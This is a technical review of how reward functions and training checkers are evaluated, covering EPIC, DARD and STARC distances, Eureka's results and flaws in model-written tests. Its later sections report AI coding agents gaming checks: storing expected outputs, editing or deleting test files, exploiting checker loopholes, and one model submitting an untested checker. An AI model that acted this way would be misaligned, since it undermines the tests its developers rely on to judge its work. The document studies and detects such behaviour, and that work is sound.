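The variety of runs in a sample matters as well as their number. Muslimani and colleagues took four runs each from agents with low, medium and high scores, and they recommend including different kinds of runs. In the cup task, comparing one clean run with a faster run that spills would reveal the missing spill term, which 100 clean deliveries at different speeds could not do. No sample can rule out mistakes on runs outside it, but a designer can include the failures that would matter most.

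This is an advantage over comparing trained policies, since a person can rank a dropped cup even if no agent has ever dropped one.

### When appearances mislead

People can also misjudge what they see. *The Role of Human-in-the-Loop Preferences in Reward Function Learning for Humanoid Tasks* describes a volunteer who watched six videos of a humanoid and picked the best and the worst without knowing the task scores. The volunteer correctly picked the worst, which scored 0.192, but chose the best by comparing running speeds and preferred a robot that scored 4.520 to one that scored 5.937.

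In Eureka's study, most viewers also preferred a slower robot, but they may have cared about its gait. This volunteer was trying to judge speed, so the choice looks like a mistake. A single case can't show how common such mistakes are.

Even one mistake by a volunteer can lower the score of a correct reward. The volunteer's two choices imply an order for nine pairs of videos, and the task's score agrees with eight of them. A reward that ranked the six runs perfectly by task score would therefore get (8 − 1) / 9 = 0.78 when tested against these choices.

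Occasional random mistakes are manageable. Suppose a person gets each pair wrong with probability e. A pair that should add 1 to the total then adds (1 − e) − e = 1 − 2e on average, so without ties, every reward's expected score shrinks by the same factor. With a 10% error rate, a perfect reward averages 0.8 and the original cup code averages 0.27. The better reward still scores higher if there are enough labels. The 2026 paper proves a more general result for its smooth version in the limit of large α. If the chance of an error is below one half on every pair, the best reward is the same as with perfect labels.

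Shared mistakes are worse, because asking more people only increases confidence in the wrong answer. For example, if the camera angle hides the spill, most viewers may prefer the faster delivery. Ma and colleagues describe the gait of the preferred humanoid as safer and more stable, but viewers voted based on its appearance. Counting falls or measuring impact forces would test safety better, and the researcher could show viewers those numbers next to the video.

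### Whose preferences count?

Faithfulness concerns what the designer wants, but raters are often other people. In the Lunar Lander study, the expert was one of the researchers, so the labels came from someone who had set the goal. In the food-and-water study, there was no real expert. The students who compared Eureka's robots hadn't written the instruction, and the robot that most of them rejected fits its literal wording better.

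The students' votes are still relevant. The researcher who gave the comments wanted the robot to run upright, and the students' choices suggest that other people could see the improvement. For some tasks, outside opinions matter in their own right, as with passengers and pedestrians, who have a stake in how a car drives even though they didn't write its instruction. But a behaviour that 15 of 20 strangers like can still be wrong for the person who asked for it.

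Small differences in what the designer wants can change how the code scores. Suppose the designer of the cup task would rather have the agent drop the cup after two seconds than stand still for ten, perhaps because a quick failure wastes less time. The original code then misorders only the pair A and B, and the code with the spill penalty misorders only the pair C and D. Both score 0.67, so the version that penalises spills no longer has the higher coefficient.

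## What does comparison with an expert's reward show?

Many benchmark tasks come with a reward function that an expert wrote and tuned, which researchers can use as a reference for generated code. They can train agents on each reward and compare how well the agents perform, or measure how similar the two functions are. These methods can give conflicting results, because an agent trained on the generated reward can score higher on a test than one trained on the expert's, even when the two functions are very different.

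### Eureka's results against human rewards

Ma and colleagues made both comparisons. Each of their 29 tasks had a reward written by the researchers who designed the task. The paper's main result is that Eureka's rewards outperformed these on 83% of the tasks, with an average gain of 52%.

The 83% corresponds to 24 tasks. In the detailed results, Eureka did about as well as the experts or better on all nine tasks from the simulator's own collection and on 15 of the 20 two-handed tasks. That total is also 24, so the headline figure seems to count ties as wins.

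The 52% comes from a human-normalised score, which puts tasks with different units on one scale:

score = (generated − sparse) / |expert − sparse|

Each term is the average value of the fitness function F for agents trained on that reward, and "sparse" means training directly on F. Suppose F is running speed, and agents reach a speed of 2 with the sparse reward, 6 with the expert's and 8 with the generated one. The score is (8 − 2) / (6 − 2) = 1.5, so the generated reward's improvement over the sparse reward is 50% larger than the expert's.

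The score becomes very large when the expert's reward is barely better than the sparse one. One generated reward for opening a cabinet scored 11.98. If the generated and expert rewards had tied on the other 28 tasks, that score alone would have produced an average gain of 38%. To reduce this effect, Ma and colleagues limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging, which would lower the gain in this example to 7%. The lower limit also hides how far a generated reward fell below the sparse one. So the 52% comes from averaging capped scores, and doesn't mean that agents ran 52% faster or succeeded 52% more often.

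All agents learned with PPO, using settings that had been tuned to make the human-written rewards work well, which gave the experts an advantage. But Eureka could try up to 400 programs per task under those settings and keep the one with the highest F, while the expert's reward stayed fixed. On average, Eureka's rewards did worse than the experts' in the first round in both groups of tasks, and overtook them only in later rounds. An expert with 400 attempts and the same feedback might have closed much of the gap.

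### Why a higher score doesn't mean greater faithfulness

Of the two cup policies compared earlier, the careful one delivered the cup in 90% of runs and the one that always spilled delivered it in 100%. Suppose the careful policy had learned from an expert's reward with a spill penalty, the other had learned from generated code without one, and F tests only delivery. If agents trained on the sparse reward pass in 20% of runs, the generated code scores (100 − 20) / (90 − 20) = 1.14. That is 14% higher than the expert's reward, which scores 1, because the generated code leaves out the spill penalty.

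The expert's reward may have been written to serve several aims, while Eureka's search selects for F alone. The quadcopter task may be an example. Its instruction is to reach a fixed position and hover near it, and F measures only the distance to that position. As a baseline, Ma and colleagues built a version of Language to Rewards and modelled its ready-made terms on the experts' rewards where they could. The quadcopter terms cover position, upright orientation, speed and spin rate. A generated reward could beat the expert's on F while letting the quadcopter spin.

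The expert might have rewarded staying upright because it matters to the designer, or only because it helps a quadcopter learn to fly. In the second case, dropping it does no harm. A higher F doesn't show which reason applies.

### Rewards that barely resemble the expert's

Ma and colleagues measured how similar Eureka's rewards were to the expert's on the nine tasks from the simulator's own collection. They took every transition (a single step from one state to the next) from training runs on Eureka's rewards, computed both rewards for it, and calculated the Pearson correlation between the two sets of values. The correlation is 1 when the values rise and fall together along a straight line, 0 when they have no linear relationship, and −1 when one falls along a straight line as the other rises.

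Most of Eureka's rewards correlated only weakly with the experts' but trained better agents. The correlation tended to be lower on harder tasks. A few correlations were negative, including −0.30 for the cabinet reward that scored 11.98 and −0.26 for a reward that scored 1.45 on a task where a robot hand turns an object to a target orientation.

Ma and colleagues interpret this as a sign that Eureka can discover design principles that run counter to human intuition. They suggest that human rewards are less likely to be near-optimal on hard tasks, which leaves more room for improvement. Eureka's better scores support this interpretation, as does an earlier finding by Singh and colleagues that the most useful reward may not resemble the goal it is meant to achieve.

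The same results could also come from leaving out aims that F doesn't score. Harder tasks involve more joints and ways of moving, so an agent has more ways to score well on F that the expert would have disliked. Eureka's reward for the running humanoid at least matched the expert's on F, but most viewers preferred the slower robot trained with human comments. Those viewers never saw a robot trained on the expert's reward, so their vote doesn't show that the expert's reward was better. A more direct test would train agents on both rewards and measure things F leaves out, such as the quadcopter's spin.

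The published code for the robot hand appears to contain a mistake, which suggests a less flattering explanation than either. The simulator stores an orientation as a quaternion, a list of four numbers, and each orientation has two such lists, one the negative of the other. When the object is exactly on target, the code's rotation term is 1 for one list and about 1.65 for the other. The term is also 1 when the object is half a turn away, and can be as low as 0.78 at a third of a turn. So over part of the range, the agent gets more reward as the object turns away from the target. The reward probably works anyway because both of its peaks are at the correct orientation.

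In the cabinet code, one term is e raised to the power of 20 times the drawer's opening. At the opening that counts as success, this term is about 2,440, while neither of the other two terms can exceed 1. Pearson correlation measures how closely two variables follow a straight line, so such a steep curve can weaken the correlation even if both rewards rise as the drawer opens. The curve alone wouldn't explain a negative correlation.

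### The same goal with different numbers

Low correlation can also occur when two rewards are equivalent. Consider a chain of three states, with no discounting, in which the agent moves from the start to the middle and then to the goal. Here are three ways to reward it:

| Reward | Start to middle | Middle to goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Even | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Early | 1 | 0 | 1 |

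Every completed run earns 1 point under the late, early and even rewards. But the correlation between the late and early rewards is −1, the worst possible value, and the correlation between the late and even rewards is undefined because the even reward never varies.

The three rewards differ only by potential-based shaping, the bonus of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) introduced earlier. If γ = 1 and Φ is 0 at the start and the goal, setting Φ to 0.5 in the middle turns the late reward into the even one, because it adds 0.5 on the way into the middle and subtracts 0.5 on the way out. Setting Φ to 1 in the middle turns the late reward into the early one.

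In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved that adding this kind of bonus, or multiplying the reward by a positive number, never changes which policies are best. They also showed that any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy look best in some environment, so only this kind is guaranteed to preserve the best policies when nothing more is known about the environment. They traced some well-known failures of shaping to bonuses that didn't have this form.

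Subtracting one reward from the other is no more reliable than correlating them. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that two rewards can have very different values and rank every policy the same way, or have very similar values and rank policies in opposite orders. For example, multiplying the cup code by 100 changes its values but not the best behaviour. Multiplying it by 0.001 and by −0.001 gives two rewards with nearly equal values, but one favours delivering the cup and the other wasting time.

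Shaping can have a large effect in practice. Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022), in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, added potential-based shaping to a reward for steering an agent past bouncing balls. The shaped reward's correlation with the original was only about 0.18, even though the two rewards have the same best policies. Agents trained on the shaped reward also did better, averaging a return of 12.0 under the original reward, compared with 9.6 for agents trained on the original.

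A reward that correlates weakly with the expert's can train better agents just because its shaping is better. This may explain some of Eureka's results, but we can't tell how many from raw correlations.

### How EPIC compares two rewards

*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) introduced Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), a distance between reward functions that ignores shaping and scale. EPIC is a pseudometric, so two reward functions can be at distance 0 without being identical. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that this suits the problem because reward functions with different values can have the same best policies.

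EPIC first converts each reward R to a standard form C:

C(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ × (average reward for leaving s′) − (average reward for leaving s) − γ × (average reward overall)

The averages cover actions and next states drawn from chosen distributions. If shaping raises the reward for entering s′, it lowers the reward for leaving s′ by a matching amount, so the second term cancels the increase. The third term does the same for s, and the last removes any constant.

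We can work this out for the chain, which has only one action and a γ of 1. A reward function returns a number for any pair of states, even if the chain doesn't allow a move between them. Suppose the late reward is 0 for the seven pairs the chain doesn't allow, and the even reward is the late reward plus the shaping bonus for all nine pairs.

| Quantity | Late reward | Even reward |
|---|---|---|
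| Average for leaving the start | 0 | 1/6 |
| Average for leaving the middle | 1/3 | 0 |
| Average for leaving the goal | 0 | 1/6 |
| Average overall | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| Start to middle, original | 0 | 1/2 |
| Start to middle, standard form | 2/9 | 2/9 |
| Middle to goal, original | 1 | 1/2 |
| Middle to goal, standard form | 5/9 | 5/9 |

For the late reward, the move from start to middle becomes 0 + 1/3 − 0 − 1/9 = 2/9. For the even reward, it becomes 1/2 + 0 − 1/6 − 1/9, which is also 2/9. The other seven pairs match too.

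The second step is to calculate the correlation ρ between the two standard forms over a chosen set of transitions and convert it to a distance, √((1 − ρ)/2). The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. The calculation doesn't require training an agent, and a low-precision version took 17 seconds in one of Gleave and colleagues' experiments.

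EPIC can also detect differences between rewards that would not show up in the behaviour of trained agents. Gleave and colleagues compared two rewards for a small grid with a cliff. If every move goes where the agent intends, both rewards have the same best policy. If the floor is slippery, the best policy under one of them takes a longer route away from the edge. The EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.27, which indicates that they could lead to different behaviour under other conditions.

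### What EPIC guarantees

A small EPIC distance limits how much return an agent could lose by using the wrong reward. The loss is the difference, measured by the expert's reward, between the best policy for that reward and the best policy for the generated one. Gleave and colleagues prove that, for a finite set of states and actions, it is at most:

16 × K × (size of the expert's reward) × (EPIC distance) / (1 − γ)

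The size here is the square root of the average squared reward. K measures how well the chosen transitions cover what the two best policies do. If one of these policies makes a move with probability 0.5 at some point, and that move has probability only 0.05 in the chosen set, K must be at least 10.

The limit can be very loose. Suppose γ is 0.99, K is 10 and every reward is either 1 or −1, so the size is 1. An EPIC distance of 0.01 then guarantees a loss of no more than 160 points. Returns in this example can differ by at most 200 points, so the guarantee rules out only losses between 160 and 200 points.

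The guarantee also assumes that training finds the best policy for each reward and that the set of transitions covers what the best policy for the generated reward would do. It is hard to check this coverage without training an agent on the generated reward, which takes a lot of compute and is the step EPIC was meant to avoid.

### Impossible transitions and DARD

EPIC's averages include impossible moves, such as jumping straight from the start of the chain to the goal. Code that gives a reward of 0.5 for each of the two possible moves and 0 for any other pair of states matches the even version's rewards on every run the chain allows. But with all nine pairs weighted equally, its EPIC distance from the late reward is 0.38.

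Gleave and colleagues include such moves deliberately, since a move that is impossible in one environment may be possible in another. Including them makes sense if the reward will be reused in other environments, but if it will only train an agent in one simulator, they can make a harmless difference look serious. Generated code could easily behave oddly on impossible moves. For example, if it calculates the cup's speed from two successive positions, it will compute an absurdly high speed for a cup that jumps across the kitchen.

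Wulfe and colleagues designed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD) to avoid this problem. It follows the same steps as EPIC, but averages over next states drawn from a model of the environment. The comparison then depends mostly on moves that could really happen.

One reward tested in the bouncing-ball task was equivalent to the original on possible moves and returned random noise on impossible ones. EPIC gave it a distance of 0.64 from the original, while DARD correctly gave it 0. DARD also did better with a neural network trained to reproduce the shaped reward. Agents trained with this network as their reward did well, and its distance from the original was 0.69 under EPIC and 0.03 under DARD.

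But Wulfe and colleagues do not prove a limit on lost return for DARD. They also warn that it works poorly when nearby transitions all have similar rewards, as in robot tasks with short time steps and a reward based on distance to a goal. Many generated rewards for robots are probably like this. In a task with a simulated robot arm, DARD gave two learned rewards distances of 0.050 and 0.064, although agents trained on the first averaged a return of 82 and those trained on the second averaged 33. The distances ranked the two rewards correctly but did little to show how much worse the second was.

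### What STARC adds

Skalse and colleagues set out to find distances with stronger guarantees, and call the resulting family STARC, short for Standardised Reward Comparison. The calculation has three steps:

1. Convert each reward to a standard form that removes differences with no effect on how policies rank.
2. Divide each standard form by its size, so that multiplying a reward by a positive number makes no difference.
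3. Measure the distance between the results.

STARC's first step removes more differences between rewards than EPIC's does. Suppose an agent pushes a door that sticks half the time. A reward of 2 points when the door opens and 0 when it sticks has the same average as a reward of 1 point for every push. The two rewards therefore rank all policies the same way, even though shaping can't turn one into the other. STARC treats them as equivalent, while EPIC may not.

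One way to calculate the standard form is to pick any fixed policy, such as choosing actions at random, and let V(s) be the expected return from following it starting from state s. The standard form of a move is the average, over its possible outcomes s′, of R(s, a, s′) − V(s) + γV(s′). Shaping changes R and V in ways that cancel, and averaging over outcomes removes differences like the one in the door example.

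A STARC distance of 0 means that two rewards rank all policies identically, and identical rankings always give a distance of 0. Skalse and colleagues also prove two limits for environments with finitely many states and actions. Suppose an agent switches from one policy to another that the generated reward rates at least as highly. The most it can lose under the expert's reward is:

U × (STARC distance) × (highest expected return − lowest expected return)

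Both returns are measured by the expert's reward, and U is a constant. The first limit covers any change of policy that the generated reward favours, so it applies to agents that are only partly trained. The second limit is a minimum. At least one such change will lose at least a fixed multiple of the STARC distance, so a large distance means that a serious loss is possible.

EPIC has neither property. Its limit depends on the size of the expert's reward, which can be large even when all policies earn nearly the same return. EPIC and DARD can both assign a nonzero distance to two rewards that rank every policy identically.

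A researcher still can't read a STARC distance of 0.1 as a loss of 10%, because the loss depends on U. STARC's guarantees also concern the worst case. Two rewards can be some distance apart even if agents trained on either would behave the same, for example when the rewards differ only in how they rank clumsy policies that no trained agent would use.

Skalse and colleagues tested many versions of these distances on 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments. The correlation between distance and lost return was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a comparable version of STARC. A different way of measuring size and distance raised STARC's correlation to 0.873, while another choice reduced the correlation for an EPIC-based version to 0.052.

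### Dependence on the chosen transitions

In all but the smallest environments, researchers have to estimate these distances from a sample. Gleave and colleagues built a reward to show how this can go wrong. In their task, an agent has to move around a wall to reach a goal. Their "mirage" reward is the same as the true reward except near one spot on the other side of the wall, where it is higher than at the goal. They measured its EPIC distance from the true reward using transitions from random movement, an expert policy and a mixture of the two.

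| Reward | Distance, random | Distance, expert | Distance, mixture | True return after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0000 | −5.2 |
| Learned from reward labels | 0.036 | 0.034 | 0.026 | −5.5 |
| Learned by imitation | 0.572 | 0.520 | 0.404 | −27.3 |
| Mirage | 0.017 | 0.0001 | 0.397 | −30.4 |

For the two learned rewards, the distances predicted agents' performance well. But when the distances were computed on the expert's transitions, the mirage reward was indistinguishable from the true reward, because the expert never went near the spot where the two differed. Agents trained on the mirage reward still performed worst of all.

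Generated code could fail in the same way. If the sampled transitions include no spills, adding or removing a spill penalty doesn't change the EPIC distance. An expert policy alone is a particularly bad source of transitions, since experts rarely make the mistakes that penalties are meant to discourage. Gleave and colleagues recommend covering a wide range of plausible transitions. For generated code, it makes sense to include some from agents trained on that code, because they are the most likely to find its loopholes.

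Sampling can also make equivalent rewards look different. In a task with a simulated arm, Skalse and colleagues estimated the STARC distance between a reward and a shaped version of it. The true distance is 0, but the estimate was 0.90. For a reward and its exact opposite, the true distance is 2 and the estimate was 1.71. Random errors would shift both estimates this way, because they pull estimates toward 1.41, the distance between unrelated rewards. The estimates still ranked the test rewards correctly.

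A later test shows that estimated distances can even rank rewards in the wrong order. In *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment* (2026), Wang, Ou and colleagues used STARC to estimate how far two rewards were from the true reward for a simulated runner. The estimate was 0.67 for a shaped version of the true reward, which is equivalent to it and so has a true distance of 0, but only 0.25 for a version with a small bonus for an unrelated goal.

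Generated code also needs preparation before anyone can apply these distances, because they assume that a reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. One-time bonuses violate this assumption unless the state includes the reward function's memory.

EPIC's theory assumes runs that never end, as do the proofs for the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient. To apply EPIC to the cup task, a researcher would have to add a final state where the agent stays forever and earns nothing. Without that state, EPIC would treat the original code and a version with no time penalty as equivalent.

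### When the expert is wrong

All three distances require a reward to compare against. Muslimani and colleagues argue that this limits their use in reward design, where such a reward usually doesn't exist. A benchmark's expert reward can serve as the reference only if it is correct.

A reward written by an expert can train agents poorly. In the kettle task, agents trained on the expert's reward succeeded 11% of the time. When Ma and colleagues gave Eureka that reward as a starting point, the success rate was 91% after one round of revision. They suggest that experts are good at identifying which variables matter but less good at turning them into a reward.

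The expert's code in this case rewards the hands for getting close to the kettle and the bucket. Once both hands are close enough, it adds a term equal to 0.5 minus twice the distance between the kettle's spout and the bucket's handle. If that distance is more than 0.25, the term is negative, so the agent loses points for getting a good hold on both objects. Each hand had to be within 0.7 of its object, but the left hand's distance averaged 0.88 during training, so most of the time the agent probably didn't reach the part of the reward about moving the kettle. A generated reward that closely matched this one would have had the same problem.

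Experts can also get the goal wrong, as they did in the driving rewards that ranked a crash above staying parked. Knox and colleagues suspect that similar flaws are common in other fields. Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive method for validating driving rewards other than Knox and colleagues' manual checks. It judged at least one of these checks impractical to do by hand in a domain as complex as driving.

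An expert's reward and a generated one can also share a mistake. The kettle task's fitness function doesn't check whether the agent pours any water, and the expert's code has no term for water either. Generated code that also lacked this term could match the expert's reward perfectly.

EPIC distances obey the triangle inequality, so a researcher can work out how much an expert's error matters. Suppose a generated reward is 0.1 from the expert's, and the expert's is 0.3 from a reward that perfectly captures the designer's intent. The generated reward is then between 0.2 and 0.4 from the perfect one. A second generated reward that is 0.3 from the expert's could be perfect or as much as 0.6 away. The researcher can calculate only the distances to the expert's reward, so the first would look better even if the second were perfect.

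## How is reward code for training language models checked?

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a checker scores a language model's answers during training, typically giving 1 point for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one.

For a maths problem, the checker is usually a program that extracts the final answer and compares it with an answer key. For a programming task, unit tests run the submitted code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. For medical advice or an essay, another language model can mark the answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria. Language models increasingly write the tests, answer-checking programs and rubrics too, and they can leave out a requirement just as they can when writing reward code for a robot.

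### How a test loses a requirement

In a constructed example, the instruction is "Write a function `unique` that removes repeated items from a list and keeps the rest in their original order". A language model turns it into three tests:

```python
assert unique([]) == []
assert unique([4, 4, 4]) == [4]
assert unique([1, 2, 2, 5]) == [1, 2, 5]
```

All three tests are correct, but every list in them is already in ascending order, so a function that removes repeats and then sorts the list also passes. Given `[3, 1, 3]`, that function returns `[1, 3]` instead of `[3, 1]`. Adding a test with this list would check that the function keeps the original order.

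A test can also add a requirement that isn't in the instruction. If the model wrote `assert unique(None) == []`, the tests would reject a correct function that raises an error when its input isn't a list.

*SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a real test that was both too lenient and too strict. The web server Caddy failed to start when one of its settings listed several network addresses, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a test for the repair. The test failed on the faulty program and passed on the reference fix, which is the usual way to validate a new test. But it didn't check the order of the addresses, as the benchmark's official tests do. The bug report doesn't mention order, so a model that read only the report couldn't be sure it mattered. The test also required an error when the setting was empty, which neither the bug report nor the official tests require. It rejected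 only 66.2% of the wrong patches (proposed code changes) and accepted only 49.1% of the correct ones.

### False acceptance and false rejection

A false acceptance is a wrong answer that the checker accepts, and a false rejection is a right answer that it rejects. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 100 are right, and the checker rejects 10% of the right answers and accepts 5% of the wrong ones.

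| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 90 | 45 | 135 |
| Rejected | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

A third of the rewarded answers (45 of 135) are wrong because the 1,000 answers included nine times as many wrong ones as right ones. If 500 of the 1,000 were right, the same checker would reward 450 right answers and 25 wrong ones, so about 5% of the rewarded answers would be wrong. If just 10 were right, about 85% of the rewarded answers would be wrong. The checker's rewards are therefore much less reliable on tasks that the model rarely gets right.

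Training can still work when a third of the rewarded answers are wrong, as Gupta and Joshi (2026) explain in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies. A common training method samples several answers to the same question and compares each reward with the group's average. In the example, a right answer earns 0.90 points on average and a wrong one earns 0.05, so the gap is 0.85, compared with 1 for a perfect checker. In general, the gap is 1 minus the sum of the checker's two error rates, for rejecting right answers and accepting wrong ones. Random errors mostly slow learning down if the rates add up to less than 1. At exactly 1, the reward carries no information, and above 1, training favours wrong answers.

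In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, which shrinks the gap to 0.2. The model still reached 72.0% on a maths benchmark, compared with 75.9% without flips. Another model collapsed when they flipped 30%, so other models may not tolerate flipped rewards as well.

Errors that a model can learn to trigger are much more dangerous. In a controlled arithmetic experiment, the checker accepted wrong answers that contained a particular word. The model trained with this checker had an accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% for one trained with a clean checker. An error like this may barely affect the false acceptance rate at first, when few answers contain the word. But training rewards those answers, so the model produces more of them.

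### How different checkers err

Answer-matching programs mostly err by rejecting right answers. For example, a program that compares text may treat "1/2" and "0.5" as different answers. In one study in the survey, at least 99% of the maths answers that such programs accepted were right, but they rejected 7% to 14% of right answers on average. On general-science questions, they rejected 42% to 65% of right answers. Settings also matter a lot. Another study rewrote correct answers in mathematically identical forms, and four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them.

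Language models used as judges err more often by accepting wrong answers than by rejecting right ones. On one maths benchmark, a judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A rule-based program accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones. At the judge's error rates, about 78% of the rewarded answers in the 1,000-answer example would be wrong.

A judge can misapply a rubric's criteria, or the criteria can be wrong or incomplete. One study compared a weak judge with a panel of stronger models. The weak judge wrongly credited 10.3% of unmet criteria on medical questions and 19.8% on science questions. It missed 6.8% and 4.4% of met criteria, respectively. These rates measure disagreement with the panel, which could also be wrong.

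A rubric can be a poor source of reward even when a strong judge applies it. In the same study, the share of wrongly awarded credits grew when a weak judge supplied the rewards, but not when a strong judge did. Yet on 78.4% of prompts, judges that compared answers without a rubric preferred those the model gave before training. The training had improved the answers on the rubric's criteria but had apparently made them worse in ways the rubric didn't cover.

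### Measuring checkers that language models write

Two benchmarks from October 2026 measure these errors directly. In both, language models write checkers, which researchers run on labelled answers that the models haven't seen.

In *VerifierBench* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 19 models wrote programs to accept or reject solutions to 222 tasks, which included calling software tools, handling a bank customer's request and repairing code. For each task, the model received the same instruction and environment as an agent that had to solve it. The researchers ran the programs on 4,993 labelled cases, made up of reference solutions, other valid solutions, ordinary mistakes and deliberate attempts to fool the program.

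Lu and colleagues used 619 bug-fixing tasks and 82,579 patches that coding agents had written. The official tests had labelled 27,749 of the patches correct and 54,830 wrong.

| Study | Model that wrote the checkers | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% |
| Yin and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.8 | 67.7% | 86.3% |
| Lu and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | 50.2% | 88.6% |
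| Lu and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | 66.8% | 85.9% |

In both studies, these models' checkers rejected wrong answers more reliably than they accepted right ones. Yin and colleagues found the same for all 19 of their models.

Most of the false rejections in the study came from checkers that rejected everything. In a separate batch written by GPT-6 Astra, 68 to 75 of the 222 checkers did this, depending on the settings, and they produced over 93% of the false rejections. One checker for a credit-card task rejected all nine valid solutions because its list of permitted operations left out a harmless look-up. GPT-6 Astra had tried the checker on a solution of its own, but that solution didn't use the look-up, and the trial failed anyway because the model had used up its budget for running code. It submitted the checker even though no trial had shown it accepting a solution.

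A checker that rejects every answer never accepts a wrong one, so it makes the average false acceptance rate look better. GPT-6 Astra's average was 5.4%. If a third of its checkers rejected everything, the rate among the rest would be about 8%. In training, such a checker mainly wastes compute. Every answer in a group gets 0, so the model learns nothing from comparing each answer with the group's average.

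Lu and colleagues also applied a much stricter standard, which required a set of tests to fail on the faulty program, pass on the reference fix, accept every correct patch and reject every wrong one. The best model wrote tests that met this standard for 9.21% of tasks. Each task had about 133 patches on average, and misjudging one patch meant failing the task. The researchers had also removed tasks that were easy for models, so the figure doesn't measure how often model-written tests are useful in ordinary work.

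### Errors in the labels

Both studies treat their labels as correct, but checkers produced those labels too. Yin and colleagues dropped 45 of their original 267 tasks because the benchmarks' checkers were faulty. In 35 of the 45, the program that read the test results counted skipped tests as passed. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), an audit with extra tests rejected 26.8% of the patches that had passed every official test in a popular coding benchmark.

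The extra tests in that audit looked for differences from the reference fix, but a patch can differ from it without being wrong. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) distinguishes wrong patches from those that are merely different. It examines 873 solutions from a public training set that contains only solutions that had passed their tests. On cases described in the bug report, 19.4% of the solutions gave a different result from the reference fix. A language model reviewed these and judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong. Most of the other differences were harmless, such as a different order or format.

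This 6.9% is roughly comparable to the one-third in the 1,000-answer example, since both give the share of rewarded answers that are wrong. So the tests behind this training set seem to have done much better than the checker in the example. But the sample wasn't random, a second model's review put the figure at about 10%, and no person checked the verdicts.

Repairing faulty tests is difficult too. When Rajan had a language model write new tests to block known wrong patches, 61.9% of the tests failed on the reference fix. Anyone who has a reference fix can find and discard such tests by running them on it. A language model also judged whether the new tests worked. Of its approvals, 61 could be checked by running the code, and 30 of those were wrong.

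*Harvesting SWE Benchmarks from Wild Vibe Coding Sessions* (2026) describes a more thorough screen. New tests must pass on the reference fix in three separate runs, fail on the original program, and reject versions of the fix with deliberately planted mistakes. The model that writes the tests isn't shown the code of these versions, so it can't just test for the changed lines. For `unique`, a version that sorts its output would expose the gap in the three tests, if someone thought to plant that mistake. The screen is less effective at catching false rejections, since tests can pass on one reference fix and still reject other correct solutions, as the Caddy test did.

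### What developers find during training

Some developers have described faulty checkers in their own training runs. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on a language model trained to work as a team of agents, counts 305 fixes across 114 repositories of training environments. The developers had audited the environments beforehand but kept finding problems as the agents became more capable. They repeated the audit every one to three days.

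The most common problem, found in 60 environments, was that part of the reference answer reached the model, for example through feedback or an error message. In other environments, most test cases had the same expected result, so a program that always gave that result earned much of the score. The developers added tests to confirm that trivial submissions, such as empty or constant answers, score about zero. Closing one loophole often led the agents to another. The number of fixes shows that these problems were common, but it doesn't measure the error rate, and it gives serious and minor flaws equal weight.

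Another developer had language models review groups of attempts at the same task, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). If every attempt failed, a judge considered whether the cause was the task's difficulty or a fault in the requirements, environment or grading, which could reveal a checker that rejects everything. If some attempts succeeded, another judge looked for gaps in the tests and for hidden tests of requirements the task didn't state.

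OpenAI has found similar faults in coding benchmarks. Rajan cites one audit in which an estimated 30% of a benchmark's tasks were broken, and another in which at least 59.4% of 138 hard tasks had tests that rejected correct solutions. Faulty tests are probably more common among hard tasks than among tasks in general, because a task that rejects correct solutions will look hard.

### EvilGenie: three ways to detect cheating

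In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) compared three ways to detect solutions that pass tests illegitimately. They gave coding agents 154 hard programming-contest problems and left the test files where the agents could read and edit them, so an agent could cheat by storing the expected outputs or changing the tests. The main comparison used OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, with models from 2025.

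For the first detector, the researchers hid 30% of the tests for each problem, up to ten, and flagged any solution that passed all the visible tests but failed a hidden one. The second detector flagged any change to the test files. The third was a language model that read the problem and the final code. A person then reviewed the flagged solutions.

On the 145 problems with sound tests, the held-out tests flagged nine of the 435 solutions. Two were cheats, three were shortcuts that worked only for some inputs, and four were honest attempts that were too slow or missed an unusual case. The held-out tests missed three of the agents' five cheats. Two of these had failed the visible tests anyway, and in the third the agent had edited the test script but also solved the problem. Three other shortcuts passed every held-out test because the tests weren't varied enough to expose them.

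The check for file changes caught the edited script. Its other alarms came from Gemini deleting the test script after Gemini's solution had passed, which the researchers considered undesirable but not cheating.

The model judges did better. On the Codex and Claude Code solutions to problems with sound tests, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and missed no known case. When the researchers included the problems with faulty tests, GPT-5 missed 2 of 12 cases and raised three false alarms in 308 solutions.

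These results may overstate the judges' accuracy. Apart from some spot checks, the human reviewer saw only solutions that a detector had flagged, and GPT-5 was one of the detectors. A cheating solution that every detector missed would count as honest. Twelve cases are also too few to rank the best judges, and a short contest solution is easier to review than a change to a large program.

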